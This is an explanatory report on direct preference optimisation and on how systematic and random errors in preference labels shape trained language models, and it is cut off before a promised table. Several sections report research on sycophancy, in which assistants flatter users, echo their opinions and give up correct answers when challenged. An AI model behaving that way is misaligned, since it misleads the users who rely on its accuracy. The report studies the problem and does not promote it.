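# Effects of biased preference labels on direct preference optimisation

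## What does direct preference optimisation learn from a preference label?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model to favour the kind of response that people, or automated judges standing in for them, prefer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it on a large body of writing, then usually fine-tune it on example answers so that it responds to instructions, and then train it on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a classification-style loss like those used to train spam filters.

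Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes it as the most widely adopted approach to training on preferences. The datasets are large. Among open model families, *Olmo 3* (2025) used between 150,000 and 260,000 pairs per model, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) used 245,898 in a DPO stage.

### One pair, from judgement to probability

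Suppose a user tells a model that they feel tired and have trouble concentrating. Response A recommends seeing a doctor, while response B assures the user that they are healthy and suggests more sleep (example adapted from Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*). An annotator picks A. The dataset then stores the prompt, with A as preferred and B as rejected, but not the annotator's reason for choosing A or how strongly they preferred it.

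Preference labels can come from a person, a fixed heuristic or an AI judge, which is a language model that labels pairs or scores outputs. An AI judge rated the responses for *Apertus 1.5*. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a fixed heuristic supplied 125,000 pairs for one Olmo 3 model and a GPT judge supplied another 125,000.

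To learn from such records, DPO needs an assumption about how they arise. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response y to a prompt x a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and makes the probability of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged. The model also assumes that all judges share a single reward scale, so it treats disagreement between them as random variation.

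### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from an objective that older methods already used. The developer wants a policy π (the model, seen as a rule for producing responses) that earns high reward without straying far from the reference policy, the frozen model from which training began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

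The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, taken over responses that the trained model produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The setting β (beta) determines how large the penalty is for moving away from the old policy.

This problem has an exact solution. For any one prompt, the objective rearranges into a constant minus β times the divergence between π and one particular policy, so the maximum lies where π equals that policy:

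$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

In words, take the reference probability of each response, multiply it by the exponential of its reward over β, and rescale so that everything adds up to one. The rescaling term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which nobody can compute in practice. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

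$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;-\; \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) \;+\; \log Z(x)\Big]$$

The first two terms in the bracket amount to a log-ratio: the logarithm of the optimal probability divided by the reference one.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) is the same for each and cancels. What remains is the margin, the difference in implied reward between the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, written with the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$:

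$$m = \beta\,\big[\Lambda(y_w) - \Lambda(y_l)\big], \qquad \Lambda(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big]$$

Here Λ(y) is the log-ratio of response y under the model in training.

Minimising this loss is maximum-likelihood estimation, which selects the model that makes the recorded labels most probable. DPO therefore learns the reward differences that best explain the labels. Accuracy, usefulness and safety affect those differences only to the extent that they influenced which response the judge picked.

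The margin depends on the probabilities of the two responses only through their ratio, so the loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability drops faster. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, review several earlier papers that document this effect.

### How hard each pair pushes

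Training proceeds in small steps along the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The inner bracket directs the update towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one, and the factor σ(−m) scales its size. The factor is 0.05 at a margin of 3, where the model already ranks the pair as labelled by a wide margin, and 0.95 at a margin of −3, where the model ranks the pair the other way round.

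At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference policy, so every pair has a margin of zero and a weight of one half, as the derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows. Wrong labels therefore have the same weight as right ones at first, but they gain more weight than right ones as the model learns. Suppose that many correctly labelled pairs have taught the model to favour sensible referrals over empty reassurance, and that similar pairs now have a margin of 3. A mislabelled pair of the same kind then has a margin of −3 and about twenty times the weight of each correctly labelled one.

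This is efficient when the label is right, because training concentrates on the model's remaining errors. But a wrong label makes training undo something the model had learned correctly, and nothing in the loss distinguishes the two cases. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO treats every reported comparison as correct. The variant in *FocalPO* (2025) concentrates weight on pairs with margins near zero and reduces it where the model and label strongly disagree, which also reduces the weight of hard pairs with correct labels.

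### The reference policy and β

An example with only two possible responses, A ("see a doctor") and B ("you are healthy"), illustrates the effect of β. The reference policy gives A a probability of 40% and B 60%. A's reward is 1 higher than B's, so 73% of judgements favour A. At the optimum, the odds of A over B equal the reference odds multiplied by exp(1/β).

| β | Factor on the odds of A | Probability of A at the optimum |
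|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 45% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% |

With a large β, the model stays close to the reference policy, and B remains the more likely answer even though most judges reject it. With a small β, the model becomes nearly certain to answer A, even though roughly a quarter of judgements favour B. Any error in the reward difference enters the same exponent. The result also depends on the reference policy. If it had given A a probability of only 1%, β = 0.5 would have raised that to just 7%.

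Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and the online training in *Apertus 1.5* also uses 0.1. *Olmo 3* uses a β of 5 with a different loss, which divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. For two responses of 500 tokens (word fragments) each, this is equivalent to 0.01 in the original formula, which is less conservative than the other values. Real training runs stop well before the optimum in the table. The Olmo 3 team made one pass through the data and found that further tuning eventually made performance worse, at a point that varied by task.

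### Comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback

An older method for optimising the same objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang and colleagues used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). RLHF first fits a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, to the same kind of comparison under the same Bradley–Terry assumption. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the score subject to the KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists RLHF's drawbacks as its computational demands, instability and need for good preference data. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, so developers have no separate reward model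 to test for labelling errors before those errors affect the language model. Some recent methods combine DPO with a reward model. In the online DPO of *Ministral 3* (2026), the current model produces two responses to each prompt and a reward model ranks them, so the reward model's errors become errors in the labels.

RLHF and DPO are equivalent under ideal conditions. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that both reach the best policy with unlimited data if the reward model can represent the true reward and the language model can represent the ideal policy. RLHF does at least as well as DPO if only the language model fails its condition, and the reverse holds if only the reward model does. The paper also constructs a case with limited data in which RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO, because the true reward depends on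 only a few features and a separate reward model can exploit that.

Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can lower a model's average reward even when the labels are faithful. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single adjustable parameter, which can raise the probability of the first response only by lowering that of the second. Most of the data compare the first response with the third. The labels correctly favour the first, so training makes it more likely and makes the second, the best of the three, less likely. As a result, the average reward falls. A real language model has billions of parameters and is much less constrained, so the example shows only that this failure is possible. Even so, bad behaviour after DPO is not sufficient evidence of bad labels.

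### Random flips and systematic bias

Errors in preference labels can be random or systematic. Random flips reverse a preference with the same probability whatever the responses contain, as when an annotator occasionally clicks the wrong button. Systematic bias consists of errors that depend on a feature of the responses, such as length or agreement with the user, and so shift the labels consistently for or against that feature.

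Suppose careful judgement would favour A, the referral, 60% of the time. If 20% of labels flip at random, A still wins 56% of recorded comparisons. Random flips weaken the recorded preference but do not reverse it as long as the flip rate is below one half. Now suppose instead that annotators favour comforting answers and reverse 40% of the judgements that should have gone to A, but none of those for B. A's share falls to 36%, so the dataset records a preference for reassurance, and DPO fits it as closely as it would have fitted the true preference.

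*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) defines bias more broadly, as any gap between the probability that an AI judge prefers a response and the probability that humans do. Random flips would usually count as bias under that definition, because they pull every probability towards one half. This report uses the term more narrowly because random flips and systematic errors call for different remedies.

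Adding annotators reduces random variation in the averaged label but does not correct a bias they share. For annotators drawn independently, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of the averaged label as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the share of the population that prefers the response and m is the number of annotators. As m grows, the average approaches p, even if p is wrong. With 101 annotators per pair, the majority would pick A about 89% of the time in the random-flip example, up from 56% with one annotator. In the biased example, it would pick A less than 1% of the time, down from 36%, so the extra annotators would make the wrong label more likely.

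Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the general formula. If k judges have biases of variance σ² that correlate at ρ, the variance of their average bias is

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

Adding judges cannot bring the variance of the panel's average bias below ρσ², and averaging does not reduce a bias that all judges share equally. Twelve judges whose similar training gives their biases a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges. Averaging does shrink their random errors to 0.29 of a single judge's, so the panel looks precise but is nearly as biased as one member.

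AI judges come close to this picture in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) ran nine models from seven families on 1,000 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored them against the majority of 100 human annotators. Together, the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. The majority vote of simulated judges with the same error rates but independent errors was right roughly 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of these shared errors were in the same direction, with the judges seeing a contradiction where there was none. On a set of preference pairs, which is closer to the labelling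 DPO relies on, the effective number of votes was 2.0.

Human annotators can also share errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws on earlier research showing that variation in labels often has structure, and considers whether working conditions could shift many annotators' judgements in the same way. Often only one person labels each comparison, so there are no judgements to average. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors for their RLHF work, but collected only one label for most comparisons because of cost.

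### What counts as intended behaviour

Whether a label is wrong depends on the standard used. One possible standard is the annotators' considered judgement, meaning what they would choose with enough time, information and attention. By that standard, choosing the reassuring answer is an error if the annotator did so because they were tired, but not if they chose it deliberately.

Another standard is the user's interest, which the annotator may misjudge and the developer's customers may not share. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time and usually could not see the context in which a response would appear. They also acknowledge that their instructions shaped the labellers' choices and that the prompts came from business customers, who might want a model that keeps people on a platform for longer than is good for them.

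Another standard is the developer's written rules, which some companies publish as a behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The rules don't always determine which response in a pair is better. In the medical example of Buyl and colleagues, the principles are to be accurate, to refer people to experts and to reduce anxiety. All three are reasonable, but the best answer depends on how they are ranked. Buyl and colleagues call the resulting latitude "alignment discretion". They found that annotators of two widely used safety datasets had a great deal of it and often used it arbitrarily.

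The biases a study can find depend on the standard it compares labels against. Xia and colleagues compare AI labels with human ones, and Kohli compares AI judges with a human majority. Both treat the annotators' judgement as the truth, so either study would count a bias shared by all the annotators as correct.

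## Where does systematic bias in preference labels come from?

A preference label depends on the quality of the two responses, but it can also depend on how they look, what instructions the annotator had, how carefully the annotator read them and who the annotator is. If an AI judge supplies the label, its training and instructions matter too. Much of the research concerns sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user even when this makes the response less accurate or the advice worse.

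### Agreement with the user

By 2023, researchers knew that language models often echoed a user's opinions, but not whether human labels were responsible. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, and often gave up correct answers when the user questioned them. Their developers had trained them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), not DPO.

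The team then looked for the cause in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of crowdworkers' choices between responses. They sampled 15,000 pairs from its helpfulness portion and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and fit with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted the human choice correctly for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Annotators also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal.

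A further experiment used 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each one, and one response agreed with it while another corrected it. The agreeing responses were unusually persuasive, because the team picked each from 4,096 candidates using a preference model (also called a reward model). The preference model behind Claude 2 preferred them to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing response 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

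People often cite this paper as evidence that humans prefer answers that match their own views. The regression supports a modest version of that claim. The misconception experiment tested whether non-experts can tell a persuasive falsehood from a correction. It did not measure a preference for matching views, because the crowdworkers were not the users who held the false beliefs.

Later researchers extended the finding to tone. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred responses contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out theoretically when a bias in annotators' comparisons leads a reward model to score agreement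 above correction.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) questioned how much of the sycophancy in finished models comes from preference labels. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, they measured three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

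The score rose by 2.2 to 7.2 points in four of six comparisons for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the two models trained with DPO. The third model used a different preference method and showed no increase. Three models are too few to show that DPO is more prone to the problem. Human taste also can't explain every increase, since a heuristic and a GPT judge chose the preferred responses for at least one Olmo 3 model.

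### When annotators reward agreement

Agreement is often the right response, such as when a user states a correct fact, so a study that counts all agreement as sycophancy will overstate the bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates warranted from unwarranted agreement.

The AI grader classifies each claim a user makes as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or another type. It then rates the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

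The team applied it to three datasets with different annotators. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote between answers from two models. In Community Alignment, which was built to study diverse values, annotators in five countries choose among four responses. Each gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

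| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Overall gap, in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap on contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap on invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

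Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment.

The gap shrinks further if we count only inappropriate agreement, where a response fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Preferred responses were more likely to do this by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were also less likely to challenge a valid claim without good reason, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of needless contradiction.

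Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak, and often largest where agreement is appropriate. That describes HH-RLHF well but Chatbot Arena less well. When Chatbot Arena is broken down by type of claim, the largest gap, 23.4 points, was on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. These would include the claims of someone who has behaved badly towards a friend and wants to be told otherwise. Users who signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement also tended to reward agreement more. On contested claims in Chatbot Arena, the gap was 18.8 points for these users and 6.0 for users who seemed ambivalent.

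These results narrow the claim that preference data teaches flattery, since only some groups of annotators reward agreement, and only for some kinds of claim. This can still matter for DPO because a model trained on thousands of pairs in which annotators rightly preferred agreement with a correct claim could learn to agree in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the labels to test it.

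The size of the gaps also depends on the grader. The team had three AI graders judge which response in each pair was more agreeable, or whether neither was. Any two graders gave the same answer for only 54% to 61% of pairs. But all three found a positive overall gap in each dataset, so the direction of the gaps is more certain than their size.

### Length, style and presentation

The French government's public comparison site, compar:IA, had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, warn that voters may favour answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that contain more emojis, even when the information is no better. Voters may also give too much weight to an answer's opening, and some may not read both answers. They did not measure these effects on their own site, but they cite earlier studies of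 length and formatting, including *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which examines how such biases enter preference models.

Response speed may also influence preference labels. A voter may mistake a fast answer for a fluent or reliable one. If slower models also tend to write more careful answers, impatience would count against careful answers. DPO trains on the text without the response times, so it would learn to avoid careful answers. The bias would be systematic even though the voter's reason for choosing had nothing to do with the text.

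The effects of style are modest where researchers have isolated them. In the HH-RLHF regression, none of the 23 features had an effect larger than about 6 points. But features often occur together, so a long, confident and agreeable answer may have a larger advantage than any one of these qualities would give it.

### Fatigue, instructions and inconsistent raters

Annotators do not always agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use remembered information about them, had ten participants repeat comparisons they had made three days earlier. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each participant had a fixed preference and reported the opposite with some constant probability, a 68% match would imply, ignoring ties, a flip rate of 20% in each session, the same rate as in the earlier example of random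 flips. The result does not show whether the changes favoured a particular kind of response.

Fatigue is one possible cause of such changes. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labelled the sentiment of texts over several batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 at the start to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, while agreement between annotators fell. The trend was clear for two of the three. The study did not cover preference pairs, but a tired annotator comparing responses could similarly click "left" several times in a row. If the software puts the responses in random order, such clicks flip labels at random.

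The audit framework in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes how working conditions could systematically bias preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators who work for long periods under strain, perhaps with disturbing material, may come to prefer responses that validate feelings immediately and leave practical advice until later. If a fraction f of labels comes from annotators in this state, and the state raises their probability of preferring such a response by δ, the average probability rises by fδ. For example, if 20% of labels come from affected annotators and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favour of these responses.

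Correlation between annotators' states doesn't change this average shift, but it makes estimates of preferences less precise. In the paper's example, 1,000 annotators working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent annotators.

These numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure them. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge having no direct evidence of such a change in people who label preferences.

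They do offer five predictions for testing the hypothesis. The most direct is that annotators' preference for validation should grow with their cumulative exposure to distressing material, but checking this requires records only the companies have. Outsiders could test whether trained models are especially validating on prompts about trauma or loneliness and close to normal on neutral ones. That pattern alone would be weak evidence, since a company might have designed its model to respond that way.

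In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether annotators always have a preference to report. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, one annotator scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team examined 44 cases in which an annotator had scored identical material at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of these cases the material gave no plausible basis for a stable preference.

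Wording also affected harmfulness ratings in PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts had equivalent meanings but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by 13.2 points on average. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who treats all annotators alike may therefore get more permissive labels than one who filters for consistency.

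Part of this relationship may be arithmetic, because an annotator who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Consistent annotators can also be wrong, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. PluriHarms contains ratings of prompts, not preference pairs, so the 18.6% does not estimate how many DPO pairs would change.

Carelessness does not seem to explain all the inconsistencies, because they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. Unclear instructions can also lead annotators to judge by different criteria. Asked which response is more "helpful", one annotator may choose the more informative one, another the more supportive one and a third the one that is easier to act on. Each could give the same answers every time, so a consistency check would not detect the difference.

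The agreement gap is 10.6 points for HH-RLHF and 1.5 points for Community Alignment. Differences in instructions and setting may explain part of this contrast, but their effect cannot be isolated because the annotators and prompts also differed.

### Who the annotators are

Earlier research reviewed in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* found that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which texts they label as toxic. It also found that language datasets tend to match the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Recruiting more annotators from the same group would not correct this shared bias.

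Community Alignment allows a rough comparison by country. On contested factual claims, annotators as a whole slightly favoured the more agreeable response (a gap of 1.1 points), while American annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one (−4.4 points). Each choice among four responses produces three pairs, so the 684 American comparisons come from only about a third as many choices, and a difference of this size could be due to chance.

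Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation in their inconsistency, so developers cannot easily screen for it when they recruit. This is compatible with the toxicity findings, because people with different views can report them equally reliably.

Annotators' attitudes to AI may also bias their labels. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI system had suggested. The half who liked AI less were more accurate overall, because they were more likely to correct the system's mistakes. Choosing between responses is a different task, but the result suggests a possible weakness of voluntary comparison sites. Termignon and colleagues report that people who use compar:IA tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools. The site collects no demographic information, so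 nobody can reweight the votes to represent the wider population.

### AI judges

Xia and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues, who identified three biases in AI judges: they favour whichever response comes first, longer responses and output from models similar to the judge.

A bias towards the first response would affect DPO differently from a bias towards long or familiar responses. Suppose a judge ignores the content and picks the first response in 20% of comparisons. If the order is random, the judge will pick the worse response in half of those cases, which randomly flips about 10% of the labels. If one model's answers always come first, the judge will systematically favour that model's style. A preference for length or familiar output favours particular responses wherever they appear, so shuffling does not remove it.

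The judge's instructions can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded responses that validate the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

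The team then trained two versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for each of 20 values. The judge prioritised the value in one version and its opposite in the other. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to satisfy the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the opposite versions. The difference was 2.95 percentage points on average and 5.98 for supportiveness. Emphasising the value added about 2 points compared with using a neutral judge.

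The experiment shows that well-meant instructions can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to have this effect. When they tested 20 randomly chosen values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. They also used reinforcement learning, not DPO. A developer who gave the same instructions to a judge labelling DPO pairs would risk putting the same preference into the data, but the effect on the trained model could be larger or smaller.

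### When is a preference for longer or warmer answers a bias?

A longer answer may contain an explanation that the shorter one lacks, or it may repeat the same point three times. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if it gives no further information about a response's true reward once we know the prompt and the response's other features. Under this definition, an annotator is biased towards length if they would still prefer a long answer after someone replaced its useful detail with padding, but not if they prefer it for that detail.

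Preference data does not determine the true reward. Lamparth and colleagues explain that many different reward functions can account for the same choices, and that more labels of the same kind do not settle which one is right. If long answers usually contain more information, the data may fit a preference for information and a preference for length equally well. Separating the two requires other data, such as pairs that differ in length but contain the same information, or labels from people who have checked the content.

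The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. If most annotators want detail, a DPO model may learn to give it to everyone. Labels that accurately record what the annotators wanted could therefore still produce a model that irritates a large minority of its users.

Warmth raises a similar problem. The *ELEPHANT* measure counts acknowledging the user's feelings as a sign of sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) tested this measure with cold replies written to score as low as possible on it. The replies passed, but most failed a separate test of whether they offered an appropriate amount of validation. A developer who treated every preference for warmth as an error would push a model towards cold replies like these.

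A better test is whether the warmth replaces something the user needed. In the earlier medical example, if both answers recommend seeing a doctor and an annotator prefers the kinder one, we have no reason to call the label biased. But if the annotator prefers a kind answer that doesn't mention seeing a doctor, warmth has replaced needed advice. The same distinction applies to the Chatbot Arena results, where the troubling part is the large preference for agreement with invalid moral claims.

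Some cases remain hard even with this test. A grieving user may want comfort now and advice next week, and an annotator who sees only one exchange can't tell whether the advice will come. Asking the annotator again later would show whether their preference is stable, but a stable preference may still be bad for the user. The developer's standard for a correct label then determines whether that preference counts as a bias.

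## How does a biased label change the trained model?

If annotators consistently favour some feature of a response, a model trained with DPO learns to favour it too. The formulas behind DPO give the size of this effect at the optimum, provided that data is unlimited, the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators' choices, the language model can represent the best policy, and the preference pairs cover the responses the model might give.

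### A bonus for agreement

In a second version of the tired-user example, the user adds that the tiredness is probably nothing. Response A still recommends seeing a doctor, and response B now agrees with the user. A's true reward is again 1 higher than B's, so careful annotators would choose A 73% of the time.

Now suppose that the annotators like agreement. They judge each response by its true reward r plus a bonus b if it agrees with the user. Let f(x, y) equal 1 for responses that agree and 0 for all others. The annotators then choose as if the reward were r + bf, and DPO finds the best policy for that sum:

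$$\pi_b(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) + b\,f(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The exponential splits into two factors. The reference policy times exp(r/β) is, up to rescaling, the intended policy π*, which DPO would have reached with unbiased labels. So

$$\pi_b(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{C(x)}\;\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{b\,f(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where C(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The bias multiplies the odds of an agreeing response over a non-agreeing one by exp(b/β). Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove the same result for any feature that a response either has or lacks.

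With a bonus of 1.5, A's lead of 1 becomes a deficit of 0.5. Annotators now choose A only 38% of the time, and DPO learns a margin of −0.5. The preference reverses in the same way for every pair in which the accurate response leads by less than 1.5. If it leads by more, it stays ahead, but by 1.5 less than it should.

The bonus does not change the ranking within each group, so the biased model still favours a good correction over a poor one, and a good agreeing answer over a poor one. A test that compared only answers of the same kind would not detect the bias.

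Collecting more labels from the same annotators would not reveal the bias either, because they choose exactly as unbiased annotators would if B were worth 1.5. Ferrara and colleagues prove that when several annotators judge the same pairs, comparing their votes shows how much more biased one annotator is than another, but not how biased they are on average.

### Why a small β enlarges the effect

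DPO fits the margin to the labels for any β. But the margin is β times a difference in log-ratios, so a smaller β requires a larger change in probability to reach the same margin. If the recorded preference for B corresponds to a margin of 0.5, the log-odds of B must rise by 0.5 when β is 1 and by 5 when β is 0.1.

A bonus of 1.5 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.35 at β = 5, by 4.5 at β = 1, by 20 at β = 0.5 and by about 3.3 million at β = 0.1. Much smaller biases also matter when β is low. A shift from 50% to 56%, about the largest effect of any single feature in the regression by Sharma and colleagues, corresponds to a bonus of only 0.24, but at β = 0.1 that bonus multiplies the odds at the optimum by 11.

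β magnifies correct preferences in the same way, so it cannot separate them from the bias. At β = 5, a model that starts with even odds between A and B would end up choosing A 55% of the time with careful labels and 48% of the time with biased ones. The large β has limited the damage mainly by limiting what the model learns.

### Random flips shrink a preference

Random flips work differently. Let P be the probability that an annotator prefers A, and let η be the probability that the label then flips. The dataset records A as preferred either when the annotator prefers A and the label survives, or when the annotator prefers B and the label flips:

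$$P_\eta = (1-\eta)P + \eta(1-P) = P + (1-2P)\,\eta$$

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove that DPO's optimum reproduces this probability. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$P_\eta - \tfrac12 = (1-2\eta)\left(P - \tfrac12\right)$$

If each label is flipped with probability η, the preference probability's distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2η. The labels therefore still favour the preferred response on average when η is below one half. They carry no information when η equals one half, and they favour the other response when η is higher.

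Flipping 20% of the labels lowers the preference for A from 73% to 64% and the margin from 1 to about 0.57. Strong preferences shrink the most, because even if every annotator preferred A, the dataset would record A as the winner only 80% of the time. No margin can therefore exceed 1.39, and a true margin of 5 would become 1.36.

A developer who knew the flip rate could undo the distortion. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, reach the same optimum and then solve for the clean margin m in terms of the noisy margin m′:

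$$e^{m} = \frac{e^{m'} - a}{1 - a\,e^{m'}}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

For a margin of 0.57 and a flip rate of 20%, the formula gives the original margin of 1. Some corrected losses build on this relation. No such formula can recover the true margin from biased labels alone, because the labels do not determine b.

### The two errors side by side

The table converts these margins into the odds that the trained model answers A, assuming the reference policy is equally likely to give either response. It also includes a second pair, in which an agreeing and a non-agreeing response are equally good. In that pair, A is the response that does not agree.

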